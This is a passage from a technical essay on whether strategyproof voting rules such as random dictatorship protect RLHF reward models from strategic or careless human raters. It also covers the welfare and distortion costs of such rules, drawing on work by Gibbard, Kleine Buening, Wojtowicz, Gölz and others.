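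Allowing a small chance of an inefficient result doesn't let a strategyproof rule move far from random dictatorship. Suppose a strategyproof lottery over m options never gives an option more than a (1 − ε)/m chance when everyone prefers the same other option. Brandt and colleagues (2022) prove that random dictatorship must make up at least a share ε of that lottery. With three options and a 10% limit on that chance, the share is at least 70%.

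They also prove that no strategyproof lottery among m options can guarantee more than a 2/m chance to a majority winner, an option that beats every other option by majority. Randomized Copeland reaches this limit, which is why A gets 67% in the example. With 20 options, the guarantee falls to 10%. So a rule that reliably picks the majority winner can't be strategyproof unless the rankings people can have are restricted.

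### When some rankings never occur

The theorems assume that people might rank the options in any order. For some questions, this is too pessimistic. Someone whose ideal answer is 200 words long will probably prefer 300 words to 400. Preferences are single-peaked if the options lie on a line and each person has an ideal point, with options becoming less appealing to that person the further they are from it in either direction.

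Suppose five people want answers of 100, 150, 200, 400 and 500 words, and the rule picks the median, 200. The person who wants 500 gains nothing by asking for 1,000, because 200 is still the middle value, and asking for less than 200 would make the answer shorter. If the rule used the average instead, asking for 1,000 would raise the result from 270 to 370 words, closer to the 500 that person wants. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits Black with showing in 1948 that the median rule is strategyproof and picks the majority winner.

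In 1980, Hervé Moulin identified all the rules without chance that are strategyproof, are efficient and treat people equally when preferences are single-peaked. *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) calls these generalized median voter rules. With n people, the rule takes the median of their n ideal points and n − 1 fixed values that the designer chooses in advance. For the five people above, four fixed values of 0 would make the rule pick the shortest request, 100 words. Four fixed values of 250 would make it pick 250, because some people want less than that and others want more. The designer can thus set a default length without giving anyone a reason to lie.

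The five-rater example is also single-peaked if the options lie in the order A, B, C. Three ideal points are at A and two are at B, so the median rule picks A, while the Borda rule picks B. If an A supporter claims to prefer C to B, the submitted ranking, A-C-B, is not single-peaked. But ruling out such rankings doesn't make the Borda rule strategyproof. If two people rank A-B-C and one ranks B-A-C, A wins by 5 points to 4. The third person can force a 4-4 tie by submitting B-C-A, which is single-peaked.

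Answers usually differ in more than one way, which makes the median rule harder to apply. If people's preferences about length and tone don't depend on each other, taking the median on each dimension can still be strategyproof. But if the ideal length depends on the tone, dictatorships can again be the only strategyproof rules that respect unanimity.

A much looser restriction is that there is always a majority winner. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (Brandt, Lederer and Tausch, 2023) cites strong evidence that real elections usually have one. Under this restriction, picking the majority winner is strategyproof. If A is the majority winner and someone prefers B, that person already counts for B in the vote between A and B, so they can't make B beat A by lying.

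Brandt and colleagues (2023) prove that, when the number of people is odd, the only strategyproof lotteries on such rankings are mixtures of this rule and a random dictatorship. The result covers only lotteries in which each option is certain to win for some set of rankings.

The restriction is fragile, because you can't tell from a single ballot whether a majority winner exists. If three people rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so there is no majority winner and the rule needs a fallback. If the fallback gives A any chance, the person who ranks A last can submit C-B-A instead, so that C beats both other options and wins for certain. That person benefits from lying if they like C almost as much as B. If the fallback gives A no chance, it must give some to B or C, and whoever ranks that option last can do the same thing. Brandt and colleagues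 (2023) show that adding even one set of rankings without a majority winner can leave random dictatorships as the only strategyproof lotteries of this kind.

### Ties, utilities and groups

Gibbard's theorem also assumes that nobody ranks two options equally. If people can report ties, a rule can let a fixed dictator choose first and a second person choose among the dictator's joint favourites. This rule is strategyproof, but it isn't a mixture of unilateral and duple rules, because the second person's ballot matters only when the dictator reports a tie. But whenever nobody reports a tie, any strategyproof rule that allows ties must still give the same result as some mixture of unilateral and duple rules.

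A more promising change is to prevent manipulation only by people with certain utilities. One of Lederer's rules always picks an option that more than half of people rank first. If there is no such option, it draws with equal chances from all the options that someone ranks first. In the five-rater example, it always picks A.

Suppose instead that two people rank A first, two rank B first and the fifth ranks C over B over A. Honest ballots give each option a one-third chance, but the fifth person can make B win for certain by ranking it first. If they value C at 10 and A at 0, lying helps them when they value B above 5. With three options, the rule is strategyproof for anyone who prefers their favourite to their second choice by at least as much as they prefer their second choice to their last.

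This works because people with a strong favourite have little reason to settle for a compromise. It is harder to remove the incentive to misreport for people who are nearly indifferent between their top two options. Lederer proves that if an efficient lottery must be strategyproof for them too, it can't guarantee an option a probability much higher than the fraction of people who rank it first, which a random dictatorship already gives it.

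Finally, the definition covers only manipulation by one person acting alone. Suppose two people rank the options A-B-C and C-B-A, and each values their first choice at 10, B at 9 and their last choice at 0. A random dictatorship gives A and C an equal chance, which is worth 5 on average to each person. If both agree to put B first, each gets 9. But either person could secretly switch back to their true favourite and get 9.5 on average, so the agreement requires trust or enforcement.

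Lying together makes both people better off here because a random dictatorship can choose a compromise only if someone ranks it first. A stricter form of efficiency requires that no other lottery gives everyone higher expected utility. Gibbard proved that, with at least three options, any strategyproof voting rule that meets this requirement gives all the power to one fixed person.

The median rule is more robust. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) reports that, for single-peaked preferences, a rule resists lies by individuals exactly when it resists lies by groups. Majority vote between two options also resists groups, since any group that would benefit from the other option winning is already voting for it.

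Under a random dictatorship, a group can gain by lying only if its members have different favourites. If they all want A most, each false first choice lowers A's chance of winning. They could still raise that chance by casting extra ballots under other names, which strategyproofness does not prevent.

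## Whether the guarantees carry over to reward models

Gibbard's theorems suggest an argument for training reward models on single random raters:

1. Raters care how the finished model behaves.
2. They can guess how their labels will change it, so some will lie if lying helps.
3. A random dictatorship removes any gain from lying.
4. Developers should therefore train reward models on verdicts from single, randomly drawn raters.

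The claim about random dictatorship is a theorem, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it because one-label sampling is a different procedure. The claims about raters' motives also need evidence.

### Lying under one-label sampling

In the five-rater example, suppose a random rater judges each comparison, and one of the three A supporters picks C over B whenever asked. With enough labels, B's vote share against C falls from 100% to 80%. Whether the lie pays depends on how the finished model uses its scores:

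| How the model answers | Everyone honest | One A supporter lies | Does the lie pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score of the three | B 100% | A and B tie | Yes |
| Samples from all three | A 38%, B 51%, C 11% | A 41%, B 41%, C 18% | For some raters |
| Samples from a random pair | A 40%, B 47%, C 13% | A 40%, B 40%, C 20% | No |

The sampled rows assume a penalty weight of 1 and a starting model that gives every answer equally often. If the model always gives the highest-scoring answer, the lie works as it does under the Borda rule, which is why Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have an incentive to misreport. If the model samples from all three answers, the lie helps an A supporter who values A at 10, C at 0 and B at less than about 3.4. The lie never helps when the model chooses between two answers at a time.

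Soft labels would give the same results in every row, because they train the reward model towards the same scores. Drawing raters at random therefore gives no protection by itself.

### What one strategic rater can do

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied methods that estimate each rater's rewards separately and then choose one policy for the group. In their model, a rater's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of known features. Each rater judges a fixed set of comparisons and chooses with Bradley-Terry probabilities. A rater lies by choosing as if they had different weights.

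Two raters are enough to show the problem. Suppose answers are scored on two features, detail and humour. Answer a scores 0.5 on both, while answer b scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on humour. Rater 1 values only detail and rater 2 values only humour, each with a weight of 1. The Pessimistic Social Welfare method is designed to maximise total reward. If both raters report honestly, it selects a, which has a total reward of 1, compared with 0.75 for b. Rater 1's share of that total is 0.5.

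Now rater 1 pretends to dislike humour as much as they like detail. Answer a then appears to be worth nothing to rater 1, so its total drops to 0.5 and the method picks b. Rater 1 gets 0.75 and rater 2 gets nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which aims to make the least satisfied rater as satisfied as possible.

One liar can do much more damage in the extreme case. Suppose all the other raters care only about one feature, the liar cares only about a second, and nobody cares about a third. Answer a has a lot of the first feature, and answer b has a lot of the third and a trace of the second. By pretending to care intensely about the third feature, the liar gets b chosen. This gains the liar almost nothing, since b has so little of the second feature, and it deprives the other raters of nearly all the value they would have got from a.

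This works because the liar can claim a preference as strong as everybody else's combined. In the example with 101 raters, each of the 100 honest raters has a weight of 1% of the permitted maximum, and the liar claims the maximum. Ordinary pooled training limits influence more tightly because each label counts once, however strongly the rater feels. A rater who supplies 1% of the labels on a comparison can shift its vote share by at most one percentage point, though that could still reverse a close result.

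### A median of individual rewards

Full strategyproofness can be very costly in welfare, so Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's labels most probable.) It works as follows:

1. Fit separate weights to each rater's labels.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the region that very probably contains the weights behind those labels. The region shrinks as the rater supplies more labels.
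3. Pick one set of weights from each rater's region and take the median weight for each feature. Doing this for every possible pick gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each policy by the least favourable of those medians, and choose the policy with the best score.

The median limits the effect of exaggeration here as it did for answer length. If three raters give humour weights of 1, 2 and −1, and the third acts as though their weight were −10, the average falls from 0.67 to −2.33, but the median stays at 1.

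With probability at least 1 − δ, the most that rater i can gain by lying is

$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d + \ln(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here k is the number of raters, d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater and C is an unspecified constant. The factor κ_i is smaller if rater i's comparisons cover more of what a policy might do. Quadrupling the number of comparisons from each rater cuts the limit by about half. If the developer knew everyone's weights exactly, no rater would ever gain by lying. The remaining incentive to lie comes from estimation error, which can give a near-zero weight the wrong sign.

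The proof assumes that the model can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others, so the policy depends only on the sign of each median weight. The two-answer example breaks this assumption because the model can't add detail without losing humour. The method also needs labels linked by rater and many comparisons from each rater. One term in the bound on lost welfare grows as k/√n, where k is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons from each. Keeping that term constant with twice as many raters takes four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many labels in all.

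Kleine Buening and colleagues also conclude that the policy approaches the highest average reward as raters and labels increase. This requires the median weight to approach the average weight. They derive that from an assumption that extreme weights are rare, but the assumption isn't enough. If 70% of raters give humour a weight of 1 and 30% give it −3, the median is 1 and the average is −0.2, however many raters take part. The method would then make answers as funny as possible, although the average reward would be higher with as little humour as possible.

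Even so, the median shows that a developer can pool raters' preferences and still limit the gain from lying, without drawing anyone at random.

### When ordinary training resists lies

Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a more favourable result for ordinary training. Their Theorem 2 concerns questions with two answers and rules that count only which answer each person prefers. Under such a rule, which they call voting by issues, the votes on a question determine the probability of each answer. An extra vote for an answer must never make that answer less likely, and an answer that everyone votes for must be chosen.

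Every rule of this kind is strategyproof. A person's expected benefit is a sum over questions, and on each question an honest vote can only move probability towards the answer that person prefers. Voting honestly is therefore best on every question, and no combination of dishonest votes can give a higher total.

Majority vote on each question is one such rule. Another gives each answer a probability equal to its vote share, with each person's vote weighted by their chance of being drawn in a random dictatorship. Proposition 2 shows that this rule has the same expected effect as the random dictatorship. Gibbard's theorem leaves fewer rules available because it allows rankings that can't occur under Theorem 2's assumption that utilities are weighted sums of features.

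Corollary 1 extends the result to reward models. Pooled training has the same expected effect as voting by issues, so nobody gains by lying, provided that raters make no mistakes, the training questions match those in use, and the model samples its answers. This equivalence doesn't require each rater's share of the labels to be the same on every question, as the match with a random dictatorship does. The bottom row of the table above is an example.

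The proof also works for soft labels and even for majority labels, because an extra vote for an answer never makes a majority for it less likely. So even where the guarantee holds, it gives a developer no reason to prefer sampling a single rater per comparison.

Noise in the labels breaks the guarantee. Corollary 3 assumes that raters choose with Bradley-Terry probabilities based on whatever preferences they decide to report. Every rater then gains by exaggerating the strength of all their preferences. For instance, a rater who would honestly pick x 70% of the time does better by picking it every time.

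This is hard to call lying, since the instructions ask for the better answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues define honesty as choosing with one's natural probabilities, and they acknowledge that defining it by individual labels would blur the line between manipulation and correcting noise. But exaggeration changes the result, because it makes mild preferences count as much as strong ones.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also give a limit on how far noisy training can be from a random dictatorship. If everyone picks their favourite at least 99% of the time on every question, the difference in impact is at most about 1% of the average size of the feature differences. At 80%, the limit is 25%. The repeated choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggested a rate of about 80%, so the 1% limit probably doesn't apply to real raters.

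The example with detail and humour shows how the two papers fit together. Suppose a developer trains one reward model on equal numbers of labels from both raters:

| Raters' choices | Share of labels for b, rater 1 honest | Share for b, rater 1 pretends to dislike humour |
|---|---|---|
| Always the preferred answer | 50% | 50% |
| Bradley-Terry probabilities | 47% | 53% |

Without noise, rater 1 already votes for b every time, so pretending to dislike humour changes nothing. With noise, pretending makes rater 1 choose b more consistently. A model that samples its answers then gives b slightly more often, but one that always gives the higher-scoring answer switches from a to b.

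Corollary 1 therefore depends on noiseless labels, sampled answers and two options per question. Kleine Buening and colleagues studied methods that use noisy labels to estimate how strongly raters feel and then pick the single policy that looks best. In the five-rater example, some raters gain by lying when the model samples from three answers. A chatbot has noisy raters and far more than two possible answers, so its developer shouldn't rely on the corollary.

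### Whether raters try to steer

Many raters, such as contractors who may never use the model, have little reason to care what it does. Coyne notes that OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT counted against candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Candidates therefore have a reason to guess what the researchers prefer, and a random dictatorship wouldn't remove it, because they want the job rather than a particular model behaviour. Ordinary users who rate answers have a larger stake in the model, but *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that they are harder to check, because developers can't give anonymous users contracts or performance tests.

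To label strategically, raters also need some idea of how their labels will affect the model. An and Du argue that raters become strategic once they understand how the developer combines labels. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that raters may have less incentive to lie if they don't know the rule or the other votes, but they compare relying on this ignorance to relying on secrecy for computer security.

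How much a rater needs to know depends on the lie. The A supporter who picks C over B must know that B is the main rival and that C is too weak to win. A rater who exaggerates only has to suspect that the others will rate the response higher. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three people rate a response from 0 to 10, and their honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6, which average 5. If the first person gives 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to their honest rating of 3.

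There is little evidence that raters do this, and there seems to be no published field study of people misreporting their preferences to steer a language model. The nearest evidence comes from *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), which reports five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 participants each, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. People who knew that their choices would train an AI changed their behaviour to teach it to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit. They kept this up in a later session, even after the researchers told them that their choices would no longer train the AI.

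People do try to steer an AI when they know they are training it, but they don't seem to do it by calculating their own advantage. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three more experiments in which accepting unfair offers would have earned participants more, both immediately and later. Participants rejected the unfair offers, which suggests that they followed intuition. A strategyproof rule removes the gain from a calculated lie, so it may have little effect on people like this. Their choices may even be what a developer wants, if the aim is to learn how people think an AI should behave.

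People do game other algorithms. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) cites Uber drivers who coordinated when they logged on and off to affect surge prices. The drivers had money at stake and could see prices change, while raters can't see how their labels affect the trained model. But a rater who lies consistently looks just like one with unusual tastes, so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that raters don't lie strategically.

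### Raters who save effort

Carelessness is much better documented, although the clearest figures come from tasks other than comparing AI answers. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) had to discard the work of 23 of its 41 crowdworkers, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowdworkers passed a deliberately simple attention check, despite screening and a bonus for passing. Some raters may also ask a chatbot for the answer. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) banned this, blocked known AI browser agents and flagged participants who copied text from the screen.

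Strategyproofness doesn't help with any of this, because it doesn't make reading two long answers worth the rater's time.

*How Humans Help LLMs* models a careless rater as someone who reads a comparison with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. If η is 0.8, a 70/30 split becomes 66/34, and both one-label sampling and soft labels train towards this diluted split. If raters are equally careless on every comparison, all the Borda scores move towards one half by the same proportion, so their order doesn't change. A strategic rater, by contrast, tries to change which answer comes first. Other careless shortcuts are more harmful than coin flips. For example, always picking the longer answer adds a bias that more labels won't remove.

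Majority voting can outvote an isolated careless rater, who has a full share of influence when one rater is drawn at random. Suppose every careful rater prefers x to y, and 20% of raters flip coins. With one random rater per comparison, 10% of the labels are wrong. A majority of three reduces this to 2.8% but requires three times as many ratings. Soft labels from three raters still give y a 10% share on average, so the protection comes from discarding minority votes. If 10% of people really preferred y, majority voting would discard their honest votes in the same way.

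Developers can also look for careless raters directly by comparing each rater's labels with an expert's, but this works poorly when tastes differ. If careful raters and the expert each have a 70% chance of picking response x, a careful rater agrees with the expert 58% of the time, while a rater who picks at random agrees 50% of the time. *How Humans Help LLMs* estimates that on three of four preference datasets, telling careful raters from careless ones would take 100 to 500 checks per rater, even under ideal conditions.

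The paper recommends giving raters some comparisons twice. If careful raters repeat their choice 68% of the time, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, they differ from raters who choose at random by 18 percentage points instead of 8, so a developer needs roughly a fifth as many checks. The method works even if every comparison other than the repeats is rated only once. But it won't catch raters who lie consistently or always pick the longer answer.

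A company can then tie pay to the results. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares a fixed bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with the rate of repeated choices. Both schemes fall short of what the company could achieve if it observed effort directly. Doubling the number of checks halves the shortfall with steadily rising pay, but reduces it by only about 30% with a fixed bonus.

Other payment schemes compare raters with one another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes peer prediction, which uses payments to encourage truthful answers when nobody can check them directly. The simplest version pays people for matching another rater. This gives people with minority tastes a reason to hide them, since someone who expects 70% of others to pick x earns more by picking x. Schemes such as Bayesian truth serum are designed to avoid this by also asking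 people to predict the others' answers.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, by Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, proposes a scheme for pairwise comparisons that would reward both effort and honesty, but they had not yet proved that it works. Payments based on agreement between raters generally require some comparisons to be labeled by more than one rater, so a developer who samples one label per comparison would also have to collect some overlapping labels.

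## What resistance to manipulation costs in welfare

A rule can make honest reporting each person's best strategy and still choose answers that serve people badly. Welfare here is the average of everyone's utility, or how much each person values the outcome. A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable welfare to the welfare the rule delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 10 means the rule may deliver only a tenth of the achievable welfare.

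Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that rater and 0 to the other nine. They share a second choice, worth 0.99 to each of them. Picking the second choice gives an average utility of 0.99. A random dictatorship never picks it, because nobody ranks it first, and instead picks one rater's favourite, which gives an average utility of 0.1. In the same setup with k raters, a random dictatorship achieves about 1/k of the best welfare.

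### The 1/k limit

If there are k raters and no utility is negative, a random dictatorship's expected average utility is at least 1/k of the highest average utility any answer achieves. Let x be the answer with the highest average utility, and let u_i(x) be its value to rater i.

1. If the rule draws rater i, it picks i's favourite, which is worth at least u_i(x) to rater i.
2. Everyone else gets at least 0, so the average utility is at least u_i(x)/k.
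3. Each rater has a 1/k chance of being drawn, so the expected average is at least 1/k times the average of u_i(x), which is the best welfare.

The same proof works for groups of raters with identical preferences. If forty raters split into two such groups of equal size, a random dictatorship achieves at least half of the best welfare, rather than at least a fortieth.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove a matching upper limit on welfare. Their Theorem 3.5 shows that, in the worst case, any strategyproof training method with k raters yields an average reward at least (k − 1)/k below the best possible. Corollary 3.6 shows that such a method's worst-case share of the best welfare is at most 1/k. If both results cover lotteries, no strategyproof method has a better worst case than a random dictatorship.

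Their proof sketch treats the training method as a voting rule and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. That theorem covers only deterministic rules, but the sketch allows the method to output a distribution over answers. More rules are strategyproof when chance is allowed, so the sketch doesn't rule out a strategyproof lottery that beats 1/k.

A different argument covers every strategyproof lottery, including those that use the strength of people's preferences. Suppose there are k raters and k answers, and each rater values only their own answer, at some tiny amount ε. The chances add up to 1, so at least one answer has a chance of 1/k or less. Now raise its rater's value for it from ε to 1. The rater still cares only about the chance of getting that answer, so if the rule responded by raising the chance, a rater with the weak preference would gain by claiming the strong one. The chance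 therefore stays at 1/k or less, and the rule delivers at most 1/k + ε of the best welfare.

Theorem 3.5 claims more, because a shortfall of (k − 1)/k requires an example in which nearly everyone loses something they value highly. Lotteries that use only rankings can't avoid this shortfall either. In a variant of the opening example, each rater has L private favourites and ranks the shared answer in place L + 1. By Barbera's classification, a strategyproof lottery that treats all raters alike and all answers alike is a mixture of two kinds of rule. With m answers, one kind gives the shared answer a chance of at most 1/(L + 1), and the other at most 2/m. Both limits shrink towards zero as L grows, so the average utility falls towards 1/k. A rule that favours particular raters or answers does no better, because some relabelling of the example is at least as bad for it. It is less clear what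 happens with lotteries that also use the strength of preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that explicitly describing all strategyproof rules for people who maximise expected utility is a long-standing open problem.

A rule that doesn't use randomness has a worst case far below 1/k. If it always follows the same rater, that rater might value their favourite answer at 0.01 while everyone else values another answer at 1, and the rule would then produce almost no welfare. The median method described earlier avoids the ceiling only by assuming that the model can adjust each feature independently.

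### When utilities can be negative

Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a harsher conclusion. Their Proposition 3 shows that a random dictatorship can deliver an arbitrarily small fraction of the maximum possible welfare, even with only two raters. Their result differs because they measure utility relative to a coin flip between two answers, so an answer that a rater dislikes gives that rater negative utility.

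For example, suppose two questions are equally common, and each has possible answers P and Q:

| Value of P minus value of Q | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 11 | −9 | 1 |
| Second question | 9 | −11 | −1 |

The best model answers P to the first question and Q to the second, which is worth 0.5 more per question than a coin flip. Rater 1 would always choose P and rater 2 would always choose Q, so a random dictatorship is a coin flip. Drawing one rater more often doesn't help, because it loses on one question what it gains on the other. Both raters favor P slightly more on the first question than on the second, but their strong disagreement hides this.

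If the same answers are scored so that each rater's less preferred answer is worth 0, the best model has an average utility of 5.5 and the random dictatorship has 5, or 91% of the best. The loss is 0.5 on either scale but the ratio changes, so a ratio of welfare means little until we know what counts as zero.

Proposition 6 limits the loss itself. Let θ_n be the weights that person n puts on the features of an answer, θ̄ the average weights, λ_n the person's chance of being drawn, and D the average size of the feature differences between two answers. Then

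$$\text{loss} \le D \sum_n \lambda_n \lVert \theta_n - \bar\theta \rVert$$

The limit holds because each person's ideal model is at least as good for that person as the best model for the group. It can be worse for the group only to the extent that the person's preferences differ from the average. The limit is loose when people disagree strongly. In the example, it is about 14, while the actual loss is 0.5.

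Wojtowicz and colleagues also measured the loss on four datasets of human choices. They fitted preferences to each participant's own choices, then compared a random dictatorship with the model that maximises average utility. The majority margin is the gap between the shares favouring each answer, so an 80/20 split has a margin of 0.6. The last column is what the loss would be if every question had the average margin and everybody cared equally about every question:

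| Dataset | Average majority margin | Measured loss | Loss with equal margins and stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should receive a kidney | 0.66 | 15.7% | 34% |
| Community Alignment | 0.60 | 26.0% | 40% |
| Which recipients should get donated food | 0.52 | 31.0% | 48% |
| Trolley problems (Moral Machine) | 0.41 | 41.8% | 59% |

The measured losses are smaller because people agreed more on questions with more at stake. They are still substantial, and they grow as opinion becomes more evenly divided. These percentages are shares of the gain over a coin flip, so they would look smaller on a scale without negative values. They also depend on fitted preferences, and the food data come from only 19 people.

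### Treating costs as distances

Many results on distortion avoid the problem of the zero point by treating disagreement as distance. Each rater and each answer is a point in some space, and the distance between them measures how bad the answer is for that rater. The rule takes only rankings as input. Distortion is now the expected average distance from the raters to the answer the rule picks, divided by the lowest achievable average distance.

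The opening example can't happen here. If the shared answer is close to you and your favourite is closer still, the two answers must be close to each other, so your favourite is also fairly close to everyone else near the shared answer.

Choosing the favourite answer of one rater drawn at random gives a much better guarantee. Let x be the answer with the smallest total distance from the raters, and let d be distance. Rater i's favourite is no farther from i than x is, so it lies within 2d(i, x) of x. Choosing it instead of x adds at most 2d(i, x) to any other rater's distance and nothing to rater i's own. Averaged over the draw, the total distance is therefore at most 3 − 2/n times the smallest possible, where n is the number of raters. Anshelevich and Postl (2016), in *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences*, prove this bound and show that it is tight. In their worst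 case, n − 1 raters sit exactly at x, and one sits about halfway between x and another answer, w, but slightly closer to w.

The guarantee improves if people have clear favourites. If each person's favourite costs them at most a fraction α of what their second choice costs, the distortion is at most 2 + α − 2/n.

Feldman, Fiat and Golomb (2015), in *On Voting and Facility Location*, proved that no strategyproof lottery has a distortion below 3 if ballots name only a single favourite. For full rankings, they proved a limit of 7/3, so their results don't rule out a strategyproof lottery that uses full rankings and has a distortion below 3. Fain, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Random Dictators with a Random Referee*, cite them for the limit of 3 but apply it to all strategyproof rules, including those that use full rankings.

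With three or more answers, Gibbard's results imply that no strategyproof rule that uses only rankings, not distances, can guarantee lower distortion than picking a rater uniformly at random. Suppose everyone ranks x first. They might all be located exactly at x, so their total distance to x would be zero, and any chance of choosing another answer would make the distortion infinite. A rule with finite distortion must therefore be unanimous, and the only strategyproof and unanimous lotteries are random dictatorships. Giving raters unequal weights doesn't lower the worst-case distortion, because the halfway rater in the worst case could be the one with the largest weight. The lowest distortion these rules can guarantee is therefore 3 − 2/n, which approaches 3 as the number of raters, n, grows.

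Strategyproof rules can do better when there are only two answers. Anshelevich and Postl show that choosing each answer with probability proportional to the square of its votes lowers the distortion to 2, the best possible. This rule is still strategyproof, because a vote for an answer always makes it more likely. With a 70/30 split, the rule picks the more popular answer 84% of the time. A policy with a penalty weight of 0.5 follows the same rule if the reward model has learned the vote shares and the starting model gives both answers equal probability.

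A strategyproof lottery can also achieve a distortion of 2 if all the raters and answers lie on a line and the rule knows where the answers are. Feldman and colleagues do this by picking one rater's favourite at random, giving favourites near the middle of the votes a higher chance. The median rule, which uses no randomness, has a distortion of 3 on a line.

### Going below 3

The best deterministic rule also has a distortion of 3 in general, as Shah (2026) recounts in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*. The limit comes from an example in which two voters disagree about two options, with one voter located at their favourite and the other halfway between the two. Whichever option the rule picks, its total distance to the voters may be three times the minimum. A coin flip averages only twice the minimum.

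Lotteries that are not strategyproof can achieve metric distortion below 3. The best proven bound fell to 2.753 in 2024 and then to 2.5, and Shah lowered it to 2.1441 in August 2026. A month later, *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) lowered it to 2.1248. AI models supplied the main ideas for the last two proofs. No lottery can guarantee distortion below about 2.1126, so little room for improvement remains.

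These rules build on stable lotteries. A lottery over answers is stable if, when two answers are drawn from it, a random rater prefers any given third answer to both at most a third of the time. In the five-rater example, the stable lottery gives A 80% and B 20%. With one draw instead of two, the limit is one half and A wins for certain, as in a majority vote. As the number of draws grows, the lottery approaches the 60% and 40% of a random dictatorship. Shah's rule makes the number of draws random (1, 2, 9 or 10), and Cai and colleagues replace it with a carefully chosen curve.

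| Rule | Distortion | Strategyproof? | What the rule needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Borda score | Can be very large | No | Vote share for every pair |
| Copeland | 5 | No | Majority winner of every pair |
| Best rule without chance | 3 | No | Full rankings |
| Random dictatorship | 3 − 2/n | Yes | One person's favourite |
| Stable lottery with two draws | 7/3 | No | Favourites in every set of three |
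| Best known lottery | At most 2.1248 | No | Full rankings |

The top two rows are for policies that always give the highest-scoring answer after training on either vote shares (Borda) or majority labels from very large panels (Copeland).

The lotteries that achieve the lower figures are not strategyproof, but their guarantees still assume that raters submit honest rankings. If raters lie, the guarantee applies to the distances implied by their ballots, not their real ones. These lotteries also need more information. Cai and colleagues report that no rule can beat 3 if it uses only the vote shares for pairs, or if it always picks somebody's favourite. Developers therefore can't get below 3 by collecting more anonymous comparisons of two answers, but asking raters to pick the best of three could lower the limit to 7/3.

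### The risk of a bad draw

An average can hide a small chance of a terrible result. In the worst case for a random dictatorship with 100 raters, 99 sit at x and one sits halfway between x and w. The rule picks x 99% of the time and w 1% of the time, and the raters' total distance from w is 199 times their total distance from x. The average total distance is 2.98 times the minimum, although any single draw gives either the minimum or 199 times the minimum.

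Fain and colleagues measure this risk by squared distortion, the worst-case expected value of the squared cost ratio. Squaring gives more weight to rare, very high ratios. In the example, the squared distortion is about 397. They prove that if a rule asks people only for their top few choices, its squared distortion grows at least in proportion to the number of options, even if it asks everyone.

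Their alternative, the random referee rule, draws three people. Two name their favourites, and the third chooses between those options. A bad result now requires at least two of the three people to favour it. In the example, the chance of w falls from 1% to 0.03%, the expected cost falls to 1.06 times the minimum, and the squared ratio falls to about 13.

In general, the random referee rule has a squared distortion of at most 21, however many people or options there are. Its ordinary distortion is therefore at most 4.583, a weaker guarantee than the random dictatorship's 3. The rule does better in less extreme settings, such as when the options lie on a plane and everyone is located at their favourite. Its distortion is then below 1.97, while rules that use only people's top few choices approach 2 at best.

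The rule isn't strategyproof when there are three or more options. The referee has no reason to lie, but someone whose favourite would probably lose can gain by naming a compromise that the referee might accept. Giving up strategyproofness means the compromise in the opening example could win if people named it, although honest raters would never name it.

The risk of a bad draw matters most when a developer draws one person for a whole training run, because no later draws can balance it.

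### The distortion of standard training

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply the same measure to methods that learn from noisy comparisons. Each person assigns each answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between two answers with Bradley-Terry probabilities, where a parameter β sets how consistent the choices are. A person who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one with probability σ(β).

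Suppose β is 10, and 4.7% of people value answer x at 1 and answer y at 0. Everyone else values y at 0.01 and x at 0. The small group picks x almost every time, while the large group picks y only about 52.5% of the time. As a result, y gets just over half of the votes, but x has about five times y's average utility. As the large group's preference weakens, the ratio of average utilities in examples like this approaches β/2.

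Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback guarantees a distortion of about β/2, and that no method can guarantee a much lower one. This method looks for a policy whose answers raters prefer at least half the time to those of any rival policy. It uses the vote shares without turning them into scores. In the five-rater example, it would always give A.

Standard RLHF has higher distortion than Nash learning even when the policy can move freely away from the starting model, and exponentially higher distortion when the policy must stay close to it. If the pairs of answers in the training data are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit. Gölz and colleagues leave open how high the distortion is when the starting model generates the pairs, which is common in practice.

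All of these results assume honest raters, but raters with Bradley-Terry probabilities can gain by exaggerating. If everyone exaggerated fully, β would effectively be infinite, and the guarantee of β/2 would be meaningless.

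## The case for proportional influence

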